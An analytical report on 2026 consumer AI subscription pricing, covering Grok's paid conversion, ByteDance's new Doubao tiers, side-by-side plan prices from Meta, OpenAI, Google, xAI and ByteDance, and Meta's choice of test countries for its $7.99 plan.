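Grok had 117 million monthly users in March, so 1.6% of them paid for SuperGrok. Fortune (2026) compared this with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. The comparison somewhat understates Grok's paid share because it leaves out X Premium subscribers, whose plan also included more access to Grok. Including them gives 5.4%, but that is too high, since many presumably subscribed for the checkmark. The 117 million also includes anyone who used a Grok feature on X during the month, perhaps only to have a post explained, whereas OpenAI usually reports weekly users. A monthly count includes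 more occasional users, which lowers the conversion rate.

The share of X's users who pay for social features may be more relevant to Meta. X had 4.4 million Premium and Premium+ subscribers among its 550 million monthly users, or 0.8%. The same share of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users would be 29 million people, about twice the number of subscriptions and trials Meta announced in September.

Subscription revenue rose by $365 million in 2025 and by another $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). In February, Sacra put X's subscription business at $1 billion a year, or about $19 a month for each of its 4.4 million subscribers. If everyone paid the full American price, roughly a third of them would have had the $40 plan. SuperGrok's 1.9 million subscribers would add about $680 million a year at $30 a month each, or less if many had chosen Lite.

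On these estimates, subscriptions brought in about $420 million a quarter. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) put SpaceX's AI revenue at $2.56 billion in the second quarter, so subscriptions made up perhaps a sixth of it. The AI segment also includes X's advertising and income from renting out data centres. Jewett's *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX in Q3* (2026) reported that the segment had overtaken Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, by the third quarter. Because the segment includes so much other income, its growth is poor evidence that more people are paying for Grok.

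## ByteDance: charging for Doubao in a market used to free chatbots

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, launched Doubao in 2023. Doubao is now the most popular chatbot in China. By June 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile figures cited by 路 (2026) in *豆包收费背后*. That was more than its two nearest rivals combined, Alibaba's Qwen (167 million) and DeepSeek (129 million). ByteDance did not charge users for Doubao until 24 June, when it began selling subscriptions at 68 yuan (about $10), 200 yuan and 500 yuan a month.

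### From a listing to a sale

The prices were public for seven weeks before the plans went on general sale. On 4 May, Doubao's page in Apple's App Store listed all three prices (Caixin, *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao*, 2026). ByteDance told the newspaper 北京日报 that it was exploring extra services on top of the free one and was still testing the details (*豆包拟推付费订阅服务 大模型将告别免费时代？*, 2026).

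Doubao's official WeChat account confirmed a paid professional version on 3 June. A week later, some users began seeing subscription prompts in expert mode, a setting for harder questions, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包专业版灰度测试开放* (2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 25)* (2026) reports the full launch on 24 June. ByteDance kept the prices it had listed in May.

### What the plans include

The allowances below come from *豆包专业版上线* (新京报, 2026). The yearly prices and the image and video details come from *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* (杨, 2026), which describes the June test. The dollar figures use the rate of 6.82 yuan to the dollar from *ByteDance explores AI monetization for Doubao with paid subscription tiers* (Li, 2026).

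| | Free | Standard | Enhanced | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | 0 | 68 yuan ($9.97) | 200 yuan ($29.33) | 500 yuan ($73.31) |
| Price per month if paid yearly | | 57 yuan ($8.41) | 171 yuan ($25.02) | 424 yuan ($62.17) |
| Allowance for expert mode and office tasks (free tier = 1) | 1 | More than 5 | More than 20 | More than 50 |
| Monthly price per Standard-sized allowance | | 68 yuan | 50 yuan | 50 yuan |
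| Model for office tasks | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | Doubao 2.1 Pro | Doubao 2.1 Pro | Doubao 2.1 Pro |
| Extra images and video | | Images | Images and video | Largest allowance of both |

The main attraction is the office task mode, an agent that can operate the user's own computer and browser, run tasks on a schedule, and produce documents, slides and simple websites. Free users can try it with a weaker model. Subscribers also get priority at busy times.

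Enhanced costs about a quarter less than Standard per unit of usage, but Advanced gives no further discount. Advanced costs 500 yuan for ten times the Standard allowance, which is two and a half times the price of Enhanced for two and a half times the usage.

ByteDance kept nearly all ordinary use free. Free users get unlimited basic chat, web search, and questions about pictures, web pages and files. They can also make some images, videos, slides and spreadsheets.

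### Whether 68 yuan is a low price

Converted into dollars, Standard costs about a quarter more than ChatGPT Go does in the United States and half as much as ChatGPT Plus. Some Chinese users complained that Doubao was more expensive than ChatGPT, which is true only of Go. (OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so few of them could have switched anyway.)

Doubao's Standard plan is expensive relative to Chinese incomes. Twelve months cost 816 yuan, about 2% of China's average disposable income per person, which was about 41,300 yuan in 2024 according to official statistics. The same share of the average American's disposable income, roughly $64,000, would be about $105 a month. Most of Doubao's subscribers probably live in cities, where the average was about 54,200 yuan, but even on that basis the American equivalent is about $80 a month.

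ByteDance's entry plan is therefore not a low tier like Go or Meta One Core. Morgan Stanley similarly thought the price was aimed at creators and knowledge workers rather than Doubao's mass audience, as quoted in 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*. The nearest thing to a low tier is the six-month student promotion ByteDance announced at launch, which cuts Standard to 38 yuan ($5.57).

### The cost of a free chatbot

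The best evidence on Doubao's costs is an estimate by the Chinese business publication LatePost, reported in 信報's *字節跳動丨豆包傳每日收入不足百萬 重心轉企業服務*. LatePost took the prices ByteDance charges developers, adjusted them for profit margins and how people use the app, and put Doubao's computing bill at tens of millions of yuan a day. Text chat cost a few fen (hundredths of a yuan) per user per day, while reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video conversations needed several to dozens of times as much computing.

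LatePost also reported that Seedance, ByteDance's video model, had earned more than 1 billion yuan in one month, almost enough to cover Doubao's computing costs. On those figures, Doubao's computing would cost about 35 million yuan a day. If text chat costs 4 fen a day for each of 200 million daily users, it accounts for 8 million yuan of that, and more expensive features account for the rest.

Guolian Minsheng Securities, a brokerage, gave a much higher estimate of 132 million to 240 million yuan a day, which may include usage outside Doubao. ByteDance's models process more than 180 trillion tokens a day, which would cost 144 million yuan at the 0.8 yuan per million that ByteDance has charged developers for input. But that total includes tokens that other companies buy from ByteDance's cloud business.

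These costs explain why ByteDance could leave text chat free, but only partly explain which features it charges for. Voice and video conversations are expensive too, yet ByteDance promised in June to keep them free. It seems to charge for features that are both costly to run and useful at work, where customers can compare the price with the time saved. Ending free voice chat would have saved computing but driven away people who use Doubao for companionship or entertainment and have other free apps.

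Before Doubao introduced subscriptions, it earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, LatePost reported. That is at most half a fen a day per daily user, or about 2 US cents a month, compared with Meta's roughly $5.10 from advertising.

### Rivals that pay people to use them

When ByteDance started charging, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao were all free, according to AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China’s largest AI chatbot* (2026). Months earlier, around the Chinese New Year in February, Tencent ran a 1-billion-yuan cash giveaway for Yuanbao, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment for Qwen users, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. ByteDance bought an exclusive partnership with the state broadcaster's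 New Year gala.

Doubao peaked at 145 million daily users, Qwen at 73.5 million and Yuanbao at 40.5 million. Yicai Global reported that the apps fell quickly in the store rankings once the campaigns ended and kept far fewer users than the companies had expected. People who switch apps to get a free meal will presumably do the same to avoid a fee.

AFP called Doubao the first major Chinese chatbot to introduce a paid subscription, but smaller ones were already charging. Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, had four plans from 49 to 699 yuan a month, and Zhipu also sold memberships. Baidu, a much larger company, started even earlier, in November 2023, charging 59.9 yuan a month for the better version of its Ernie chatbot, or 49.9 yuan with automatic renewal. It stopped charging in April 2025. Baidu's subscription mainly offered a stronger model and better images, which rivals could soon match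 for free. An agent that completes office work may be harder to replace, although 虎嗅网's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026) argued that most of Doubao's basic office features were already standard among its competitors.

According to the same article, Chinese users would pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for AI, which is close to Kimi's entry price and well below Doubao's. Still, an average is a poor guide to the best price. If nine people would pay 30 yuan and one would pay 200, the average is 47 yuan, but a company charging 47 would get only one subscriber, who would have paid 200. Each subscriber also uses a lot of computing, which gives ByteDance another reason to prefer a few subscribers at a high price.

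### How users responded

The first reaction was hostile, and posts threatening to uninstall the app spread in early June. Lv, in *ByteDance’s AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version*, blamed speculation about the fees for Doubao's first monthly fall in users, a drop of 6.1 million (less than 2%) in May. In June the number rose to a record 382 million, even though ByteDance confirmed the fees early that month. Either most of the people making threats didn't mean them, or they calmed down once they learned that ordinary chat would stay free. The June figure covers only one week of sales, though, so it doesn't show how people reacted once they ran into the paid limits.

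路 interviewed some of the first subscribers. A blogger on the 68-yuan plan said it collected articles from rival accounts several times faster than the free version, with no mistakes that she could find. But a few spreadsheets used up her allowance, and she had to wait hours for more. A chemistry teacher liked having Doubao design virtual experiments but thought even 68 yuan was a lot on his salary. An online seller on the 200-yuan plan thought the price was worth it because she estimated that the plan brought in at least 2,000 yuan a month in extra income. Three subscribers who were at least partly satisfied can't show how common such people are, but their accounts are consistent with the idea that Doubao's price suits those who earn money from it.

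According to 虎嗅网, many of Doubao's users are students and older people with little need for office tools, while professionals who do need them often think other products are better.

By late July, ByteDance had not disclosed how many people were paying for Doubao, and no later count seems to have appeared. In Morgan Stanley's scenarios, Doubao has 345 million to 525 million users, 0.3% to 3% of them subscribe, and subscriptions bring in $101 million to $1.5 billion a year. Both ends of that range work out to about $8 a month per subscriber, so the bank appears to have assumed that nearly all subscribers would choose Standard, many at a discount.

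Even the best of these scenarios would not pay for the free service, because it would bring in about 850 million yuan a month and Doubao's computing seems to cost about 1 billion. To raise 1 billion yuan a month at 68 yuan each, ByteDance would need nearly 15 million subscribers, or 3.8% of Doubao's June users. It would need more to cover app store fees and the cost of subscribers' heavier use.

### From chat to office work

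ByteDance has since put more effort into selling AI for work. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an agent connected to Lark, its workplace messaging and document service. The agent can keep working on a cloud computer after the user's own machine is off. Anyone who installed it at launch got 30 days of subscription benefits free, according to 杨 (2026), in *豆包工作正式发布*.

By mid-November, Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and annual recurring revenue of over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) from businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. That is about 5.5 million yuan a day, more than five times the Doubao app's daily revenue in the first half of the year, and it excludes individual subscribers. Tencent's rival office agent, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users and annualized revenue of over $500 million.

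ByteDance seems to have moved staff accordingly. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relayed a LatePost report that the company was halving the roughly 50-person team for Doubao's general chat. 虎嗅网 reported in June that ByteDance would not make the share of paying users a main target for 2026.

ByteDance is still pursuing consumers. On 24 November it opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a separate personal assistant, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

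### ByteDance's chatbot abroad

Outside China, ByteDance offers a general chatbot called Dola, formerly Cici, in Indonesia, Mexico and several other countries. The yuan prices apply to Doubao, and it is unclear whether Dola has a paid plan anywhere that Meta One is on sale. If Dola is free in Indonesia, it competes there with the low tiers that Meta, OpenAI and Google sell, much as Alibaba's and Tencent's free chatbots compete with Doubao in China.

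### How far the comparison with Meta goes

ByteDance and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, already had enormous free audiences, and started selling AI subscriptions in June 2026. Each kept basic chat free and charged for features that use more computing.

But they sell quite different things. Standard is a work tool and, unlike Core, included no extra video in the June test. ByteDance also doesn't include Douyin perks in its plans, so if it publishes a subscriber count, that will be better evidence of demand for AI than Meta's 15 million.

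The two companies also responded differently to their competitors' prices. Meta matched its American rivals' $8 plans almost to the cent. Like Meta, ByteDance has a large audience and an advertising business, but it didn't sell a cheap plan. Its largest rivals charged nothing, so even a slightly lower fee would have looked expensive, and ByteDance set a price that only people who would use the office tools were likely to pay.

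## The five companies' prices side by side

The table compares list prices for individuals in late May 2026, when Meta had just announced its plans, and in early December.

| Company and date | Free tier | Low tier | Standard tier | Top tier | Where ads appear | Non-AI products included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May | $0 | $7.99 (announced) | $19.99 (announced) | None | Its social apps | Apparently none |
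| Meta, December | $0 | $7.99 | $19.99 (Muse agent: $20) | None (Muse agent: $100) | Its social apps | Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp extras |
| OpenAI, May | $0 | $8 | $20 | $100, $200 | Free and low tiers | None |
| OpenAI, December | $0 | $8 | $20 | $100, $200, $500 | Free and low tiers | None |
| Google, May | $0 | $7.99 | $19.99 | $99.99, $199.99 | None mentioned for Gemini | Storage; YouTube and home-camera plans from $19.99 |
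| Google, December | $0 | $4.99 | $19.99 | $99.99, $199.99 | None mentioned for Gemini | Same, with more storage on the low tier |
| xAI, May | $0 | $8 through X, $10 direct | $30 direct, $40 through X | $300 | X, with fewer on X's paid plans | X features, if bought through X |
| xAI, December | $0 | $8 | $30 | $100, $200 | X, with few from $30 up | X features |
| ByteDance, May | 0 | 68 yuan, $9.97 (listed) | 200 yuan, $29.33 (listed) | 500 yuan, $73.31 (listed) | Not known | None |
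| ByteDance, December | 0 | 68 yuan, $9.97 | 200 yuan, $29.33 | 500 yuan, $73.31 | Not known | None |

The prices for Meta, OpenAI, Google and xAI are US prices for monthly billing, before sales tax. ByteDance sells Doubao in China, where consumer prices normally include tax, and the conversions use 6.82 yuan to the dollar. Each Doubao plan appears in the column closest to its dollar price, although the most expensive one costs less than $100.

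The table leaves out temporary offers. In late November, for example, Google was advertising up to 50% off some of its AI plans for Black Friday.

### Where the prices cluster

Meta, OpenAI and Google all charge within a cent of $20 for their standard tiers. Prices cluster again at $100, where Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a plan and Meta sells its agent. None of the five sells individuals a chatbot plan between $10 and $19.

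xAI and ByteDance have no $20 plan; their prices jump from $10 or less to about $30. Meta has no chatbot plan above $19.99, so the only more expensive product it can offer a heavy user of Premium is its agent, Muse.

Between May and December, no company changed the price of its standard tier. Google cut the price of its low tier by $3. xAI's cheapest direct plan fell from $10 to $8, and its most expensive from $300 to $200. In August, xAI introduced its first $100 plan, SuperGrok Plus, according to Enterprise DNA's *xAI added a $100/month "SuperGrok Plus" tier*. OpenAI added a $500 plan without raising any existing price.

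IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* (2025) cites a 2024 New York Times report that OpenAI expected the price of Plus to reach $44 by 2029. Raising the price would be awkward while Google and Meta charge $19.99. A $25 plan would stand out immediately, but subscribers may take a while to notice a smaller usage allowance.

Anthropic and Microsoft fit the pattern too. Anthropic's Claude cost $20, $100 or $200 a month in May, according to Digital Applied (2026). Microsoft 365 Premium, which combines the Copilot AI with Word and Excel, launched at $19.99 a month in October 2025.

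### Whether Meta undercut its rivals

When The Next Web wrote that Meta's $7.99 plan undercut ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro by more than half, it was comparing a low tier with two standard tiers. By the same method, OpenAI's Go undercuts OpenAI's own Plus. Comparing like with like gives a different result:

| Meta's price compared with | Google | OpenAI | xAI | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tier, late May | Same | 1 cent less | 1 cent less than through X, $2.01 less than direct | $1.98 less |
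| Low tier, early December | $3.00 more | 1 cent less | 1 cent less | $1.98 less |
| Standard tier, both dates | Same | 1 cent less | $10.01 less | $9.34 less |

Meta matched its two largest American rivals on price, but Google then undercut all the others. In late May, Meta's $7.99 plan tied with Google's for the lowest price, but it was not yet on sale. Google cut its price on 8 June, so by the time Meta One launched globally in September, Core cost 60% more than Google's AI Plus, or $36 more a year.

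Meta undercut xAI by a third in the standard band, but xAI's $30 plan now also includes a code editor and a nearly ad-free X. Meta's prices are also lower than ByteDance's, though the two chatbots don't compete for the same customers. Muse's $100 plan costs a cent more than Google's cheapest Ultra plan.

Core can still be the cheapest choice for people who want Meta's app plans. Someone who would otherwise buy Instagram Plus pays $4.00 more for Core, which is 99 cents less than AI Plus costs on its own. But someone who already pays Google for 200 GB of storage can add Google's AI for $2.00.

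Meta may have made Core better value after announcing it. In May, The Decoder's *Meta One* described the app plans as separate purchases and the AI plans as offering only more computing, longer reasoning, and more images and video. If Meta added the app plans to the bundle later, buyers who wanted them got a price cut that the table doesn't show.

### What the same price buys

Google and ByteDance state their allowances as multiples of their free tiers, and xAI as multiples of its $8 plan, while OpenAI and Meta mostly promise more without saying how much. Readers can't use multiples to compare companies unless they know the starting points. For example, if one company's free tier allowed 20 requests a day and another's allowed 5 (both invented figures), doubling the first would give 40, while five times the second would give only 25.

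Usage multiples show how much more a company gives its biggest spenders. At about $100, Google offers five times the usage of its standard tier, and OpenAI apparently offers ten times, since it doubled its Pro allowances. Pro 500 launched with 25 times the Plus allowance, according to IntuitionLabs. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that the doubling covered that plan too. Pro 500 would then offer 50 times the usage of Plus for 25 times the price, though the change mainly affects coding and office tasks.

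One way to compare the companies' allowances is by what the same usage would cost a software developer. Huxiu's *OpenAI将Chat、Work与Codex额度合并，付费用户不满并引发AI订阅额度争议* (2026) cites such estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis and others. By these estimates, the $20 Claude plan's allowance was worth about $1,178 and ChatGPT Plus's $211. Among the $200 plans, Claude's allowance was worth about 2.2 times as much as ChatGPT's, and Gemini's about 1.6 times as much.

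These estimates are rough. They depend on each company's developer prices, so a company that charges developers twice as much for the same work looks twice as generous to subscribers. Huxiu also reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscriber can get about $14,000 worth of use a month. That is 66 times the figure for Plus, although OpenAI seems to have set the allowance at 20 times that of Plus. Even so, the method alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than five to one between two $20 plans. Huxiu gives no figure for Meta or for any of the low tiers.

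The plans differ in their models as well as their allowances. In October, ChatGPT's fast model could take in 54,000 tokens at once on Go and Plus and 27,000 on the free tier, according to IntuitionLabs. The $4.99 Google AI Plus plan had a limit of 128,000 tokens in June, according to Li, more than the $20 ChatGPT Plus allowed. A higher limit helps with reading a long contract, but the stronger model in ChatGPT Plus may matter more for a hard problem.

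Even a limit stated in hours can mislead, because plans with the same limit may use different models. ChatGPT Go and Plus subscribers both get three hours of voice conversation a day, but Plus subscribers get a larger model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, the Hungarian edition of its release notes.

### Limits that move while prices stay put

OpenAI warns Plus subscribers that message caps may vary with system conditions, especially when demand is high. In November it also fixed a billing error that had undercounted use of its GPT-6.2 models. Subscribers then reached their limits 40% faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster with GPT-6.2 Sol, Huxiu reports. At that rate, an Astra allowance that used to last a week would last five days. OpenAI didn't deduct the earlier undercounted usage from subscribers' allowances, and it gave them one free reset.

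OpenAI had also announced a single usage limit shared by ChatGPT and Codex, due in December, with only quick chat exempt. Until then, a Plus subscriber who had used up Codex could still ask the chatbot's reasoning model to look at code. Plus still costs $20, but under the shared limit it is worth less to people who used to exhaust both allowances.

Free tiers can get worse too, and this is even harder to check. As ByteDance prepared to charge for Doubao, users complained that the free version had declined. One student told Sixth Tone that it "forgets everything within 10 minutes". ByteDance may have reduced the free service, but heavy traffic could have had the same effect, or users may have become more suspicious after hearing about the fees.

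### Independent comparisons of the low tiers

No one seems to have published a test that runs the same tasks through Core, Go, AI Plus and Grok's $8 plan. Most comparisons repeat the companies' feature lists, which go out of date quickly. Zapier's comparison of ChatGPT plans, for instance, lists Codex as unavailable below Plus, but by June OpenAI was giving free users some access.

Two reviewers saw much of the value of these subscriptions in something other than the chatbot. In January, Android Central wrote in *Google is finally bringing a cheaper AI Plus subscription to the US* that the plan was sensible, but that people already paying for Google's larger storage plan benefited most because they got the AI at no extra charge. BGR concluded in June that most people could do without Meta's subscriptions, but that the app plans might be worth buying.

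### One buyer: 100 images and some long reasoning

Suppose an American wants 100 images a month and one long reasoning answer a day. At xAI's developer prices, that would cost $3.26 to $9.26 a month, not counting input tokens. xAI charges developers 2 to 8 cents an image, according to Leviim, so the images would cost $2 to $8. It charges $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.7, so 30 reasoning answers of the average length that Chung and colleagues measured would cost $1.26.

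That is close to the price of a low tier, so one of those plans ought to be enough. The companies' published limits don't confirm it:

| Plan | 100 images | Long reasoning | When the allowance refills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Plus, $4.99 | Twice the free tier's overall usage; no number | Gemini 4 Hydrogen only; uses the same allowance | Every five hours, up to a weekly limit |
| Meta One Core, $7.99 | More than the free tier; no number | No longer advertised | Monthly |
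| ChatGPT Go, $8 | More than the free tier; no number | Luna model only; no number | Not stated |
| Grok Plus, $8 | No number | Latest models promised only from $30; uses the same allowance | Weekly |

Go is the only plan with enough information to attempt a calculation. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free vs Plus vs Pro* (2026), an unofficial guide, puts Go's limit at about 20 images a day, or 600 in a 30-day month. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, published in January, OpenAI promised ten times as many images as on the free tier, which would give free users two a day, or 60 a month. On those figures, the free tier falls 40 short of 100 images a month, and Go exceeds that total by 500. But the daily figure is an outside guess, and OpenAI's current description of Go no longer mentions the multiple.

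If the buyer needed all 100 images in one weekend, Go's estimated limit would allow only 40. Meta's monthly allowance would suit that buyer better if it covers 100 images.

The reasoning half of the request is harder to satisfy because, on Google's and xAI's plans, each long answer also uses up some of the image allowance. At xAI's developer prices, one such answer costs about as much as two of the cheapest images, though xAI may not deduct usage in the same proportion.

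AI Plus is the cheapest paid plan that offers both images and reasoning, so it is a reasonable first choice for someone who has run into the free limits. A buyer who needs a stronger model has to pay about $20 for ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro. Meta One Premium costs the same, but Meta advertises only more images and video at that price. To find out whether a low tier is enough, the buyer has to subscribe for a month and track their usage.

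## Why Meta charged $7.99 and began in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia

Press reports of Meta's announcement in May give no reason for the price or the choice of countries. Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, introduced the subscriptions in an Instagram video. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Meta launches paid subscriptions across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*, she promised Meta AI subscribers "more capacity, bigger, more complex requests, and more room to create" and said the company was still "testing and learning". Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, spoke to Bloomberg the same day. In The Star's version of the Bloomberg story, she discusses selling the app plans worldwide and perhaps adding agents later, but not why Meta picked those three countries.

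Meta's spokespeople have described the AI plans, the limits on its glasses and the Muse subscriptions as ways for heavy users to pay for the extra they use. That is a reason for having paid plans, but it doesn't explain why Meta chose $7.99 rather than $5 or $15.

Reaching people in poorer countries could explain why Meta tested the plan in Guatemala and Bolivia, but not in Singapore, which is one of the ten richest countries in the world by income per person.

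### A year's subscription as a share of income

At US prices, a year of Core costs $95.88 and a year of Premium costs $239.88. Singapore's gross national income was $74,750 per person in 2024, according to HistorySaid's *Singapore GNI per Capita 2020s*, which uses World Bank data. For Guatemala and Bolivia, the table uses the limits of the World Bank's 2025 income groups, as given by Our World in Data. The World Bank has classed Guatemala as upper-middle-income and Bolivia as lower-middle-income in recent years.

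| | Income per person | Year of Core | Year of Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $74,750 | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| Guatemala | $4,636 to $14,375 | 0.7% to 2.1% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Bolivia | $1,176 to $4,635 | 2.1% to 8.2% | 5.2% to 20.4% |

Average incomes in Guatemala and Bolivia are probably much closer to the boundary between the two groups than to the far ends of these ranges, so Core would take roughly 2% of either. Relative to income, Core costs at least 16 times as much in Bolivia as in Singapore, where the same share of the average income would be about $129 a month.

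National income per person also includes company profits and government revenue, so households have less than that to spend. But incomes in Guatemala and Bolivia are very unequal, and a software developer in Guatemala City might earn several times the average. Meta could find some buyers at $7.99 in either country, mostly well-off people in cities.

Press reports quote the test prices only in US dollars, so Meta may have charged less locally. If Bolivia had the discount of about a quarter that Meta later gave India on Core, a year's subscription would cost roughly $73, still at least 1.6% of the average income.

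### A small place to make mistakes

The simplest explanation is that Meta wanted to test the plans on a small number of people first. The three countries have about 36 million inhabitants. Even if all of them used Meta's apps every day, they would be only 1% of Meta's daily users.

Meta had good reason to be careful, because a seller of AI can't know in advance how much its subscribers will use. If the average Core subscriber used $12 of computing a month and Meta kept $5.59 after Apple's fee, Meta would lose $6.41 a month on each one. It would lose $2.3 million a month if 1% of the people in the three countries subscribed, but about $231 million a month if 1% of its daily users worldwide did.

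Small countries also have enough people for testing subscription plans. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between conversion rates of 1% and 1.2%, a company needs about 43,000 people in each group. Singapore alone has about 6 million people, so Meta could have tested many versions of the plans there at once.

Over the summer, Meta renamed the lower plan and stopped advertising Thinking mode as a benefit. These changes look like the result of a test, and they would have confused far more customers after a global launch.

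The potential loss was always small for Meta, though. Meta's capital spending was about $380 million a day in the third quarter, so even the larger monthly loss in the example would be less than one day's investment. The monthly allowance also limits the loss. Meta may have worried more about a shortage of chips than about the cost.

Meta also gave up one advantage of a quiet trial by publicly announcing the dollar prices before the test began. If it had then decided on $9.99, Americans would have seen the launch as a price rise.

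The wish for a small test doesn't explain why Meta picked Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia over dozens of other small countries, such as Ireland, Uruguay and Jordan.

### Where Meta started its other paid products

Meta's choices for other products give some idea of what it looks for:

| Product | First on sale | Where Meta began |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Verified, a paid badge | February 2023 | Australia and New Zealand |
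| Instagram Plus | April 2026 | "Select markets" |
| Meta One plans for creators and businesses | Around the start of June 2026 | Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh |
| Meta One's AI plans | June 2026 | Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia |
| Muse | September 2026 | United States |

(Meta also started selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in Europe in 2023. It did so to comply with EU privacy rules, so it wasn't free to pick the market.)

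Meta Verified began in two rich, English-speaking countries with a combined population of about 31 million. The three countries in the AI test have a similar combined population, but Meta could not learn about poorer customers from the Meta Verified launch.

The creator plans are a better comparison, because Meta announced them on the same day as the AI plans. They also started in a mix of rich and poor countries. Saudi Arabia is rich, Thailand is in the middle, and Morocco and Bangladesh are much poorer. Meta probably put one rich country in each group on purpose. The two groups also share no countries, so neither test could affect the other's results. If a small business in Singapore could have chosen between Premium at $19.99 and the Essential business plan at $14.99, Meta would have found it harder to tell why people bought either.

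The creator test was much larger, covering more than 300 million people. According to MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*, the creator plans offered a badge, protection from impersonators, better placement in feeds and search, and more detailed statistics. None of these takes much GPU time, so the larger test fits the idea that Meta was being careful with computing power. But creators and businesses are a small minority of users, so Meta would have needed a larger population to find enough of them anyway.

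The length of the trials also fits this explanation. Instagram Plus, which costs Meta almost nothing to provide, went from a trial in April to a worldwide launch at the end of May, while the AI plans took about three and a half months.

Muse is the exception, because Meta launched it first in the United States even though it costs more to run. But Meta could cap the number of Muse users through invitations or waiting lists, as it later did in India, so launching in a small country isn't the only way to limit the load.

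### Learning what people will pay

Starting in countries with different income levels would help Meta decide what to charge in the rest of the world. Most of its users live outside rich countries, and it would want to know how many of them would subscribe at the American price.

Charging $7.99 in all three countries shows Meta how many users in each will subscribe at that price, but not whether another price would earn more. Suppose 2% of users subscribe to Core in Singapore and 0.2% in Bolivia. For every 1,000 users, Meta then collects about $160 a month in Singapore and $16 in Bolivia. Charging $3.99 in Bolivia would earn more only if over 0.4% of users subscribed, and Meta would have to try that price to find out.

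The countries differ in language and access to US dollars as well as income. Singaporeans mostly use English online, while Bolivians mostly use Spanish. Bolivia ran short of dollars from 2023, and its banks limited what customers could spend abroad by card. If few Bolivians subscribed, the reason might be the price or a rejected card. Comparing Bolivia with Guatemala helps a little to separate these causes, since the two share a language and Guatemala has had no such shortage.

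Meta could have avoided these problems by showing different prices to different people within one country. The reports mention only one set of prices, but a company would be unlikely to publicize such a test.

Meta's later prices are the best evidence of whether it learned anything from the test. Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans* gives US prices of $7.99 for Core and $19.99 for Premium at the global launch, the same as in May. If Meta was looking for the right dollar price, either its first guess was correct or it decided to keep the prices it had announced.

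Meta priced Premium in India at about what Google had charged for AI Pro, so it could have set that price without the trial in Bolivia. Core's Indian price is harder to explain, because it is well above what OpenAI and Google charge for their low tiers there. Meta may have concluded from the trial that people in poorer countries would pay more than its rivals assumed, or raised the price to account for the app plans.

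### Low advertising revenue outside rich countries

Meta earns far less from advertising to a Bolivian than to an American, so it might look to subscriptions to make up the difference. In the fourth quarter of 2023, it reported revenue of $68.44 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, $23.14 in Europe, $5.52 in Asia-Pacific and $4.50 in the rest of the world, which includes Latin America. These figures are old, and the fourth quarter is always the strongest for advertising, but the ratios have probably not changed much.

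Meta earned about $22.80 a month per user in North America and $1.50 in Latin America. After Apple's fee, Meta keeps $5.59 a month from each Core subscriber, nearly four times what it earned from a typical Latin American user. If 1% of users subscribed, revenue per user would rise by 3.7% in Latin America but only 0.25% in North America.

But this advantage depends on people in both regions being equally likely to subscribe. It disappears if North Americans are 15 times as likely, which is plausible given that Core costs at least 16 times as large a share of income in Bolivia as in Singapore. The percentage is also the wrong thing for Meta to maximise. Core doesn't remove ads, so a subscriber adds $5.59 whether they live in Ohio or La Paz, and Ohio probably has more subscribers.

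Low advertising revenue is therefore a reason for Meta to sell subscriptions in Latin America eventually, but a weak reason to start there. It doesn't explain the choice of Singapore. The Asia-Pacific average is low, but advertisers surely pay much more to reach Singaporeans than most other people in the region.

### Matching OpenAI and Google

Rivals' prices are the best explanation for the $7.99. When Meta announced its plans, both prices matched Google's exactly and were one cent below OpenAI's. Only six prices from $4.99 to $9.99 end in 99 cents, so one match could be a coincidence, but two matches with the same company are unlikely to be.

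The contents of Core also suggest that Meta chose the price first and included the three app plans to make the bundle attractive. Those plans cost $10.97 separately, so a price based on the value of the parts would have been higher than $7.99. The app plans were probably part of the bundle from the start. The Decoder described them in May as separate from the AI plans, but Bloomberg and The Next Web both reported at the time that people who bought an AI plan would get them too.

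Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI and Google offered tiers priced similarly to Meta's low tier. The Next Web and The Keyword less accurately compared that tier with the rivals' $20 plans. The Next Web concluded that Meta was competing on price, and Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reported that observers saw Meta's "half-price" service the same way.

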